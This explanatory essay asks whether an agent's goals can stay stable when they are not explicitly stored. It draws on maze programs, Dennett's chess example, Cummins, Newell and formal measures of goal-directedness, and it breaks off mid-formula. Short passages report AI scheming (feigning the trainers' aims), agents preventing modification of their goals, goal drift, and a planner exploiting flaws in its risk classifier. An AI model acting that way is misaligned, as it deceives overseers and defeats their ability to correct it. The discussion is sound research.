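# Whether an Agent's Goals Can Be Stable When They Are Not Explicitly Stored

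## Stored goals, implicit goals and three kinds of stability

People explain what other people, animals and machines do by naming goals, as when they say that a cat is after a bird or a chess program is after checkmate. They can often predict behavior well this way, even when nobody has looked inside the system to check whether it explicitly stores the goal. Philosophers of mind, decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about what such explanations describe in these cases, and about whether a goal that is not explicitly stored can stay the same while the system acts, learns and changes.

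A small maze can introduce the terms. It is a three-by-three grid with the entrance at the bottom left and the exit at the top right, and the walls leave one route between them: right, up, left, up, right, right. The other two squares, on the right-hand side, form a dead end. Two programs can solve this maze. The searching program holds a map and a written objective, which is ten points for reaching the exit minus one point for every move. It scores the routes that the map allows, including those that enter the dead end, and takes the best, which is worth four points. The table program holds no map and no objective. It holds eight entries, one for each square except the exit, and each entry gives the move to make from that square, such as right from the entrance and up from the next square. An outside observer would see both programs make the same six moves from the entrance, and would also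 see them make the same moves as each other from any other starting square.

The two programs share a policy, which is the rule, stored or not, that gives a system's action (or the probability of each action) for every history of inputs. In the maze only the current square matters, and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy for that simpler case as a function that gives each action a probability in each state. Very different programs can carry out the same policy. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a calculator that can look up a square root in a long table or compute it with a few lines of code using Newton's method, and displays the same digits either way. But tables soon become too large to build. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for playing chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries,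 so any real system that plays well has to get its moves in a more compact way.

The searching program has an explicitly represented goal, that is, a goal that some structure in the system encodes and that the system consults when it chooses. Both halves of the definition matter. A programmer could type "get to the exit" as a comment at the top of the table program, and the comment would encode the goal, but no step of the program would ever read it. If the table program has a goal at all, it is an implicit goal: one that an observer attributes to a system because of how its computation works or behaves, with no structure in it that encodes the goal. The observer's claim is a goal attribution, and it can rest on behaviour, on the system's internals or on both. (The phrase has another use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)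 gives the name "implicit goal" to a goal-like object that earns no reward, such as a key in a maze without a door. That is a fact about the maze and not about the make-up of the agent.)

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A bare goal, such as being at the exit, only sorts outcomes into two classes. The searching program's objective is a utility function because it also ranks a quick escape above a slow one. Doubling every score, or adding seven to each, would change no choice. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that preferences fix a utility function only up to such changes. A utility function can also merely describe an agent that doesn't contain one. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* treats a vacuum cleaner with three rules as rational (suck if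 there is dirt, otherwise go right from the left-hand square and left from the right-hand one), although the vacuum cleaner contains no utility function.

### What a system is built for and what it pursues

The table program is for getting to the exit, but whether it pursues the exit is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew a distinction between a system's purpose and its goal that much later work on AI relies on. A system's purpose is the job for which a designer or a training process optimized it, and its goal is whatever the system itself optimizes for. All AI systems have a purpose in this sense, but some may have no goal. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function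 "explicitly represented within the system". This definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone does not settle whether a system meets it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which a designer optimized to keep water in by going through possible designs, but which runs no search itself.

By this definition the searching program is an optimizer and the table program is not, even if the programmer filled in the table's eight entries by running the searching program and copying its moves. In that case the table's purpose is to reach the exit, but all the optimizing happened before the table existed. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that a trained model that learns the correct output for each input separately will never be an optimizer. They also explain why training might produce a program that searches. A general method for finding paths can be written as a fairly short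 program, much shorter than a list of every turn in one long, complicated maze. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a search that solves all mazes, even if it was trained on only one.

Older work uses the word "goal" differently. Russell and Norvig list "goals" for a taxi driver and a medical diagnosis system, but they add in a footnote that these need not be represented inside the agent, because they describe the measure its designers use to judge it. Hubinger and colleagues would call such a goal a purpose.

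The phrase "explicitly represented" is the hard part of the definition. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The same difficulty arises with small programs. Russell and Norvig offer their square-root routine as an agent that does well without explicit knowledge of how anyone judges it, but the loop in their listing stops when the square of the answer is within 10<sup>-15</sup> of the input, which is very nearly the standard by which it is judged. A third maze program could store the number of moves from each square to the exit and always step to the open neighbour with the lowest number. It would compare no routes and have no line that awards points, but a zero would mark the exit. Its goal could about equally well be called stored or implicit. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition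 of an optimizer. They assume that internal search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Three kinds of stability

A goal is stable across situations when it keeps predicting behaviour in new circumstances. If a woman's train fails to arrive and she cycles instead, "get to work" still predicts what she does, but "take the 8.05" no longer does. Psychologists use this kind of change to tell goals from habits. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old place gives evidence of a goal that combines with new knowledge, while a rat that keeps running there seems to be acting from habit. The dung beetle in Russell and Norvig's chapter adapts even less. It fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if somebody takes the ball away during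 the journey, it continues to the nest and makes the plugging movements without the ball.

Programs can fail in the same way. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks it up in a giant table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules, for instance by reversing the condition for winning. In the maze, suppose a builder opens the wall between the dead end and the exit, creating a four-move route. The searching program, given the new map, takes it. The table program makes its old six moves and still gets out, so "reach the exit" still predicts its behaviour, but "reach the exit by the shortest route" does not. If the builder then blocks the old route, the table program pushes against the new wall forever, and "reach the exit" no longer predicts its behaviour either.

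Stability during a run means that the goal persists while the system keeps acting. A man who goes up to the attic for a suitcase, finds a box of photographs and comes down an hour later without the suitcase has lost his goal, even though the attic was familiar to him. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from a goal it was given. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that AI agents can drift and that testers have no general criterion for it yet. When an agent reorders its tasks because new intelligence has come in, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it is still serving the same goal or has started to work towards a mistaken reading of its orders.

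A goal has stability under modification when it survives retraining or the system's changes to itself. For example, a shop assistant's goal has this stability if he still steers customers to the cheapest suitable product after his employer sends him on a course in selling expensive ones. In machines, storing a goal can make it easier to replace. Russell and Norvig's goal-based taxi goes somewhere else as soon as someone specifies a new destination, whereas a taxi that follows fixed rules for when to turn and when to go straight needs all its rules replaced. A goal may survive because the modification doesn't affect whatever produces the behaviour, or because the agent acts to prevent the modification. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) attempts to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent modification.

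A system can have any one of these kinds of stability without the others. The table program is stable during a run because its entries never change, but a single new wall stops it from reaching its goal. It is also fragile under modification. If one entry is changed so that the top left-hand square sends the program down instead of right, the program moves back and forth between two squares forever from seven of its eight starting points. If the table is stored in three copies and the program follows the majority, changing any single entry has no effect, but the program does no better in a new maze.

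The searching program has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It copes with unfamiliar mazes, but if someone puts a minus sign in front of the ten points, it will avoid exits as reliably as it used to find them. If a fault instead erased its objective after fifty moves, it would still set off towards the exit in any maze, even an unfamiliar one, but it would lose its way in mazes that take more than fifty moves.

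### Questions about implicit goals, and the evidence on them

We have assumed so far that the table program has the goal of reaching the exit, but this is open to question. A goal may be an abstract property of a whole computation, like speed, that no single line of the program contains. The standard example is Daniel Dennett's chess program, which tends to bring its queen out early although nothing in its code specifies this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) instead proposes that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from an agent's interactions with its environment.

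If the table program does have a goal, there is still the question of which goal it is. Philosophers use the term "individuation" for saying what makes a goal this one and not another. In the original maze, "reach the exit", "reach the top right-hand square" and "make these six moves" all fit the journey from the entrance. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It is rewarded for reaching doors, but a reward for reaching red things would have been the same in every training maze. The two rewards differ only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. At the extreme, the objective "do whatever this system in fact does" fits every system, even a bottle cap, so it gives an observer no information. Whether a goal counts as stable depends on which description we choose. If the exit moves to the bottom right-hand corner and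 a program follows it there, its goal has stayed the same if we describe it as "reach the exit", but not if we describe it as "reach the top right-hand square".

Coherence arguments can constrain an implicit goal only with further assumptions, for instance about which outcomes the agent cares about. An agent is coherent if its preferences or degrees of belief are consistent with a set of axioms. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk to prefer tea to milk. Defenders of such axioms often appeal to Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks exactly that history above every other. Coherence alone therefore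 doesn't show what the goals of a capable system must look like, whether or not it stores them.

No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. An example like Dennett's can make it plausible that it makes sense to speak of unstored goals, but it cannot establish that a given neural network has one. Mathematical definitions make the idea exact enough to calculate with, but they require assumptions about what counts as an agent or an outcome. A theorem holds for every system that satisfies its premises, but researchers still have to check whether a real system does.

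Researchers who study the inside of a network often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the network's internal activations. When a probe succeeds, the information is there. For a goal to count as explicitly represented, the network must also use that information, and to test this the researcher has to alter the structure that holds it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. When a probe finds nothing, the researcher may have been looking for the wrong thing. Tests of choices measure how consistent a system's preferences are, but they cannot detect storage, since the searching program and the table program would score the same in the original maze. Tests of persistence support claims only about the lengths of run, the situations and the kinds of retraining that the testers tried. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cautions that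 behavioural methods need a definition of "goal" and "agent" before they can measure anything, and that probing assumes a network holds its goals in internal states that a probe can read.

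## Arguments from examples of goals written nowhere in the system

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who brings her out too soon gives the opponent a target. The designer said that anyone playing the rival could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Dennett noted that the rival contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". He concluded that the remark describes features that are "in an entirely innocent way, emergent properties of the computational processes". No line of code has the habit, but the code as a whole produces it in game after game. (What the program "thinks it should" do is as much a belief as a goal, and the philosophers who discuss the example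 move freely between the two.)

### What would make the remark true

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives a general account of such remarks, starting from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, a person assumes that the thing will work as designed, so almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, a person treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act on them. Dennett's own chess example is a computer that will not take a knight because it knows that this would lead to losing its rook and does not want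 that.

Many people would accept this as a convenient way of talking. Dennett goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He draws on two common views of belief. On one, whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is a plain fact about his insides, like whether he has a virus. On the other, it is like whether he has style, and the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can discern them only by adopting the strategy and confirm them only by checking how well it predicts. The designer's remark is then true if it belongs to a way of predicting the program that works well enough, even if the machine contains no sentence about queens.

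This account already contains an idea of stability. In a later passage of the essay, quoted on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that absorb physical disturbances and variations "that might as well be considered random". People describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A goal of this kind lasts as long as the pattern does, however much the physical details vary.

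However, the strategy works very widely. Dennett applies it to clams, apple trees and thermostats, and he recalls an electrician who reasoned that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. The requirement that the strategy predict behavior "voluminously" is therefore important. A single kind of prediction, such as "the queen will come out early", is a thin basis for crediting something with a goal.

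The queen example also fits Dennett's rules less well than it first seems. His basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires a system ought to have, and a chess program ought to keep its queen at home early in the game. Dennett allows for false beliefs and harmful desires, but he says each needs a special story about how the system came by it, and his remarks on the chess program don't include one.

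### Four programs that bring out the queen

The philosopher Robert Cummins gives several such examples in *Inexplicit Information* (1986). He notes that Dennett may mean only that the chess program behaves as if it had the goal of bringing out its queen. He is more interested in another reading, on which the information that the queen should come out early is somehow in the system and helps explain its play, although no symbol in the system has that content. He calls this inexplicit information, and he uses the term for false information too.

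Cummins first sets aside a hypothetical chess program with a rule that, in certain circumstances, makes it construct the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. These circumstances regularly arise in the opening, when that piece is the queen. The code does not mention early queen moves, but the program constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN during the game. This goal is explicitly represented, yet someone who read only the code could miss it. Cummins finds the case boring and assumes that Dennett had in mind a program that never constructs such a representation. Still, anyone looking for stored goals has to examine what a system builds while it runs as well as what its makers put in.

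Information can also be implicit in the order of a program's steps. Cummins describes a program that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, because otherwise it could not have got that far. Its memory need not contain a record of this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit.

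A chess program could acquire the habit of bringing its queen out early through its designer's attempt to prevent it. Suppose the designer makes the program go through its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, and consider a piece only if no lower-rated one has an acceptable move. Leaving the king aside, the queen comes last, so it should move only when needed. But the designer wrote the scoring routine with the middle and end of the game in mind, and the routine gives a lot of weight to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the lower-rated pieces' moves and soon reaches the queen.

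In this piece-by-piece program, the "goal" of bringing the queen out early lies in the search order and the scoring routine together. By the time the program considers the queen, it carries the information that no lesser piece has a good enough move. Cummins agrees that the program decides, early in the game, that only a queen move will do. But nothing in the program represents bringing the queen out early as a goal, and its designer wanted to avoid doing so.

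Information can even lie partly outside the system. Cummins imagines directions to his house that use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. They contain no address, and nobody could work out from them alone where he lives, or whether a second set of directions leads to the same place. To find out, someone would have to follow them through the streets or on a detailed map. Yet a traveller who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could rightly complain that they contained wrong information. Cummins calls this kind of information domain-implicit.

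The corresponding chess program has weak tactics for taking early control of the centre of the board. Strong opponents exploit them until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. This happens repeatedly because strong opponents tend to respond in similar ways. Cummins says that the goal is, intuitively, in the environment, and that it is in fact the opponent's goal. He considers Dennett's description misleading in this case because neither the programmer nor the program ever thinks that the queen should come out early. The flaw still belongs to the program, just as the wrong information belongs to the directions that lead to the bus depot.

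The last and simplest program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". Cummins denies that this program thinks it should get its queen out early, though it looks like the clearest case of one that does. He says the programmer believed this, while the program merely executes the rule, as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". The program does represent the state of the game, including the fact that it is early. It can use those representations as premises in reasoning and, if it can learn, revise them in light of evidence. Cummins takes both features to be necessary for belief, and the queen rule has neither. The rule resides in whatever physical facts enable the machine to run the program.

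Cummins illustrates the difference with faulty appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert simply checks the plug when the appliance won't start. A system that stores the expert's rule in its memory knows what to do, while one that stores the novice's belief has to work it out, which takes longer and leads to different mistakes. But if a system has the expert's rule only as an instruction that it executes, Cummins says, it has the skill without the knowledge, because it can't reason with the rule or check it against evidence.

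One might object that the fixed-rule program does contain a representation of its rule, since a computer may store the program on a disk. Cummins replies that the stored code is a representation for the interpreter, the separate system that reads and runs the code. The chess program has no access to it. If engineers built the same program directly into circuits, even that representation would disappear.

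Cummins's verdict depends on a demanding notion of representation. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defends a looser one that comes from Dennett. A pocket calculator adds two and two without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules. Spitzer argues that the circuits tacitly represent how to do arithmetic, since they carry information about how to do it and have the function of doing it. By this standard, the fixed-rule program could count as representing its queen rule, because a programmer put the rule there for that purpose. Even the looser notion could not cover the queen habit in the piece-by-piece and centre-control programs, because their early queen moves are side effects that no part of them has the function of producing.

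Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, observes that planets move in regular ways without following rules, while some systems consult rules. Between the two he places regularities that selection preserves because they are good design. A system that designs itself, for instance by learning, can settle into such a rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. This separates a learned habit from the stretching of a rubber band. It helps little with the queen example, because selection for winning chess games would tend to remove the habit. It better fits useful goals, such as reaching the exit of a maze.

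### Changing the opponents, the piece values and the order of search

All four programs bring out their queens in ordinary games against strong opponents, so an observer who watched only those games would attribute the same goal to each. We can test whether the goal is stable by changing the circumstances. This test is a new application of Dennett's and Cummins's example, and some of the results depend on details that Cummins leaves open.

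Three changes are enough to distinguish the programs. The first replaces the strong opponents with weak ones who never threaten the knights. The second gives the rook a higher rating than the queen, and the third reverses the order in which a program considers its pieces.

| Program | Weak opponents | Rook rated above queen | Order of search reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-building | Queen comes out | Program tries to deploy a rook instead | Queen comes out |
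| Piece-by-piece | Queen usually comes out | Queen comes out, unless she is a last resort | Queen comes out, unless she is a last resort |
| Centre-control | Queen stays at home | Queen comes out | Queen comes out |
| Fixed-rule | Queen comes out | Queen comes out | Queen comes out |

The new ratings show that the goal-building program's lasting goal was to deploy the highest-rated piece, which happened to be the queen, and that it never had a lasting goal about the queen itself.

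Reversing the piece-by-piece program's search order would not stop it from bringing out its queen, even though that order seems to cause the habit. The original program considers queen moves only after rejecting every move by a lesser piece. If queen moves must meet the same standard, then whenever the program moves its queen, only queen moves are acceptable, and it would choose one of them in any search order. With the order reversed, the program would also check queen moves first in every other position, so it might bring the queen out even sooner. To stop the habit, the designer would have to give aggression less weight in the opening.

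The order does matter if the program plays a queen move as a last resort, whether or not it meets the standard. Reversing the order then makes the last resort a pawn move, and giving the rook the highest rating makes it a rook move, if the rook has one. Weak opponents may also change this program's play a little, since they may leave pieces undefended, which gives its knights and bishops something aggressive to do.

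The centre-control program keeps its queen at home against weak opponents because they don't draw it out. The other two changes make no difference to the program as long as only the queen can protect the knights. But if the designer lowered the knights' rating far enough, the program might let them be captured.

Although Cummins compares the fixed-rule program to a rubber band, it has the most stable habit of all. It brings out its queen even when its opponent has set a trap to capture the piece. If the program held the same rule as a belief in Cummins's sense, the habit might be less stable, because the program could revise the belief after losing its queen in many games. Stability across situations is therefore not evidence that a system represents a goal.

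A stable habit also differs from a goal in some respects. At the start of a chess game, the queen cannot move because its own side's pieces surround it. A program that had the goal of deploying the queen and could plan ahead would move a pawn to clear a path. The fixed-rule program would wait for a path to open if its instruction covers only queen moves that are already possible. Finding another way when the usual one fails is better evidence of a goal than repeating the same act in many settings.

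### Newell's knowledge level

Cummins explains the queen habit by the program's instructions. Engineers can also describe the same computer as a set of electronic devices, as circuits or as logic, all of which are levels below the program and its symbols. Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposes a further level directly above the symbols, where the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. One law, which Newell calls the principle of rationality, governs the agent's behaviour: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

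This definition concerns what knowledge does and leaves open how the system stores it. Newell argues that no finite structure could be an agent's knowledge, and he illustrates this with a chess position. A player may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it still could if the bishop moved, and so on without end. A program can work out any of these facts from a small description of the board, but it doesn't store them all in a list. Its knowledge corresponds to data structures together with the processes that use them. Newell treats goals as a further kind of knowledge, so they too correspond to structures and processes at the symbol level. On this view, a search for a single symbol that is the goal may fail even when the system has a goal.

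Newell recognized how close this was to Dennett's work. He thought they were both trying to characterize exactly the same class of systems and that rationality played the same part in both accounts. The main difference, as he saw it, was that Dennett's stances belonged to the observer, while his own levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". He argued that not every system has a description at every level. Not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, for example, so when that description does fit, this is a fact about the circuit. *True Believers*, published a year later, claims that belief is objective, which makes the gap look smaller than Newell suggested.

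Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because it leaves much of an agent's behaviour unexplained. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful woman whom he will have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knows and wants, we could not tell which door she chose. A theorist could remove the gap by giving her a complete set of preferences that dictates every choice, but Newell says this abandons the enterprise, because it no longer connects actions to goals through knowledge of the world. The objective "do whatever this system in fact does" has the same fault in an extreme form.

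Newell does not discuss the queen example, but his theory allows two descriptions of it. An observer could attribute to the program the mistaken knowledge that early queen moves help it win, since Newell accepts that what AI researchers call knowledge may be wrong. This would suit the fixed-rule program, at least as a summary. Or the observer could say that the habit comes from the symbol level and that the knowledge level cannot explain it. That seems the better description of the centre-control program, whose queen comes out only when an opponent forces it to. In either case, "win the game" is a much better candidate for a knowledge-level goal than "bring out the queen", because it helps predict most of the program's moves. Newell says only that such goals are "relatively stable characteristics" that an observer can infer from behaviour, and does not argue that they must be stable.

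Dennett would test the designer's remark by asking how accurately it predicts the program's behaviour, and in how wide a range of situations. Newell would ask whether that behaviour follows from goals and knowledge. Cummins would look for a representation that the program can reason with and, if he found none, for the instructions that produce the habit. A program can pass Dennett's test and fail Cummins's, so some of their disagreement is about what the word "thinks" should require.

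### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A chess programmer can say what each instruction in the program does, but it is often unclear which parts of a trained neural network are symbols. Dennett's 1989 paper describes networks in which one unit is strongly active whenever the subject is dogs. The unit looks like a symbol for dogs, but if a researcher disables it, the network still recognizes dogs almost as well. If the researcher instead disables only the units that look like noise, the network stops working.

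The dispute about goals has returned in AI safety, where some researchers worry that a trained system might scheme, that is, pretend to share its trainers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for this worry is that far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that people who make this argument often assume "goal realism", the view that goals are fundamental in explaining what a system does. They illustrate the view with a picture that Joe Carlsmith describes, in which a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals. Changing the contents of the slot would immediately redirect the engine to a new goal.

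Belrose and Pope defend "goal reductionism". On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb, each active in its own context, and talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. They count Dennett among the supporters of some form of this view, but his position matches theirs only loosely. They say that people may or may not decide to interpret a system as having a goal, while Dennett thinks that successful prediction makes it an objective fact that the system has one.

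Part of their argument is that a replaceable goal makes a system less efficient. The system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another, and it can't take all the shortcuts that its present task allows. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling one from reusable modules.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a stored objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective, so it fits the definition of an optimizer. But it can choose only among plans the language model proposes. If it considered an enormous number of them, Belrose and Pope expect it would find plans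 that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgeries, although that might also prevent lawsuits.

The example supports the claim that having an inner objective is different from pursuing it resourcefully. The inner objective is still relevant. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that estimates cost, the system would choose different plans, and anyone predicting the change would need to know about the classifier.

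Belrose and Pope make a more philosophical argument in a footnote to the post. They claim that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, and that a change of goal that never showed in behaviour would have no practical consequences. This is plausible as long as the agent stays the same. But suppose that the maze-solving table program had an impossibly large table covering every maze. It would then behave exactly like the searching program. A single minus sign could still reverse the searching program's goal, but no equally small change to the table would do the same. If "possible scenarios" include changes to the program, the two do differ in behaviour, but predicting the difference requires knowing what is inside them. So even if behaviour settles which goal a system has now, it may not settle whether the goal will survive modification.

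One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post replied that training may favour a replaceable goal for the same reason that it produces networks that work on new data, namely a preference for compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues thought this preference might also produce search. A general search method needs a replaceable goal because it breaks a large problem into smaller ones and applies the same method to each. A person planning a trip, for instance, works first on getting a visa and then on finding a flight. The commenter added that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they turned out very modular.

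This reply is weaker as evidence than as an explanation. The commenter conceded that nobody yet understands search well enough to define it rigorously or to formalize the argument from compactness, and doubted, with low confidence, that search inside the network saves space in the networks of the time. One of the post's authors answered that networks may be biased against search, or only towards harmless kinds. Even if the argument is right, it gives a reason to expect a slot for the goal, but no reason to expect any particular goal in it. Another commenter observed that a specification can be very short if it leaves the goal blank and uses whatever is in the slot as the goal.

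Researchers could test the two views by finding a structure that seems to hold a network's goal and altering that structure. If goal realism is right about the network, this single change should redirect its behaviour in many unrelated situations, and the network should pursue the new goal as skilfully as the old one. If the network has only a collection of habits, the change should affect its behaviour in only some situations, or make it less competent. Researchers could also train the network towards a new goal in a few kinds of situation and see whether it pursues that goal in very different ones. Ordinary observation is less informative, because the network could have learned good habits for every situation the researchers thought to try.

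Success in the first test would be stronger evidence than failure, because a goal could be spread over many units, like the knowledge of dogs in Dennett's example. Changing the most obvious unit would then have little effect. The answer may also vary from system to system. The commenter who defended compact search thought the reductionist view was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

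## Mathematical definitions that read a goal off behaviour

Dennett judged a goal attribution by how well it predicts behaviour, but he did not say how to measure this or when to prefer a simpler explanation. Several research groups have since tried to specify both, using definitions that do not depend on finding a stored goal. Each definition requires the observer to make choices in advance, and those choices can determine the result.

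### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description states the system's policy directly. An agent description specifies a utility function and predicts that the system will maximize it, apart from occasional mistakes. Any system can be described in both ways. The comparison depends on how well each description predicts what the system did and how much the observer had to specify to get that prediction.

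They give three examples adapted from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contains a network that chooses strong moves without looking ahead. A description of this network as a device is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win at go" is far shorter.

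To calculate the probability that the system is an agent, the observer starts with a prior probability of one half for device descriptions and one half for agent descriptions, then divides the first half among particular devices and the second among particular goals. Each description assigns a probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. Let M<sub>d</sub> be the weighted average of this probability over all the devices, and M<sub>g</sub> the weighted average over all the goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

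A simplified version of the calculation, applied to the three-by-three maze, shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the devices are all the tables that assign one of four moves to each square, and the agents never make mistakes and each aim at one of the eight squares other than the entrance. All tables have equal weight, and so do all goals. The observer watches one six-move journey from the entrance to the exit. Only one table in 4,096 has the right six entries, so M<sub>d</sub> is 1/4,096. One goal in eight predicts the journey, since an agent aiming at any other square would have turned off or stopped earlier, so M<sub>g</sub> is 1/8. The odds are therefore 512 to 1 that the system is an agent, whether it runs the table program or the searching program.

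If the observer had started with a million equally likely goals, and only one of them predicted the journey, the odds would have been about 244 to 1 in favour of a device. More evidence from the same maze would not necessarily correct a bad choice of prior. With eight candidate goals, also watching the program leave the two dead-end squares raises the odds in favour of a goal to 8,192 to 1. Further observation does not change the odds, because the best table and the best goal both predict every step.

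In principle, Orseau and colleagues would weight descriptions by their simplicity. A description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. But one possible device is a program that accepts any goal and computes the best actions for it. Every agent description therefore has an equivalent device description that is longer by only a fixed amount, so the weighting can never favour the agent description by more than a fixed factor. A prior that also penalizes slow computations weakens this effect but creates the opposite problem. It doesn't penalize the agent description for the work of computing its best actions, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They call the resulting probability subjective.

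The experiments used simpler priors. A triangle moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, along a path the experimenters chose. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which still allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under the goal hypothesis and under the device hypothesis, so a lower number means a higher probability.

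| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of one in these numbers multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds therefore favour an agent by about 940 to 1. For the inefficient path to the blue balloon, they favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explain the journey badly. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently.

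The wall-following result is weaker than it looks because avoiding walls was not one of the four candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to think the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that its behaviour no longer seems agentic once someone states the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The experiment compared that rule only with wanting a balloon, which was never a plausible explanation of the triangle's path.

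The path with a change of target is relevant to stability during a run, because the triangle set off towards one balloon and later turned towards the green one. If an agent has to keep a single goal throughout, its score on this path is 92.1, much worse than the device's. The 30.3 in the table comes from agents that may change their goal with probability 1/(t+1) at step t, so a change becomes less likely as the run goes on. The same calculation gives the probability of each goal after every step, which shows roughly when the new goal replaced the old one, provided both are on the observer's list. This one path doesn't show whether the triangle would seek the green balloon in another grid or after somebody had reprogrammed it.

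### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Knowing how likely a system is to be an agent tells us little about how strongly it pursues any particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimizing that function.

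The hypothesis has to cover incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer therefore finds the policy that achieves exactly this average and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) These policies represent agents with the same goal and different levels of skill, and they add as few further assumptions as possible. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and subtracts the success of blind guessing. As a formula, with slightly simplified notation:

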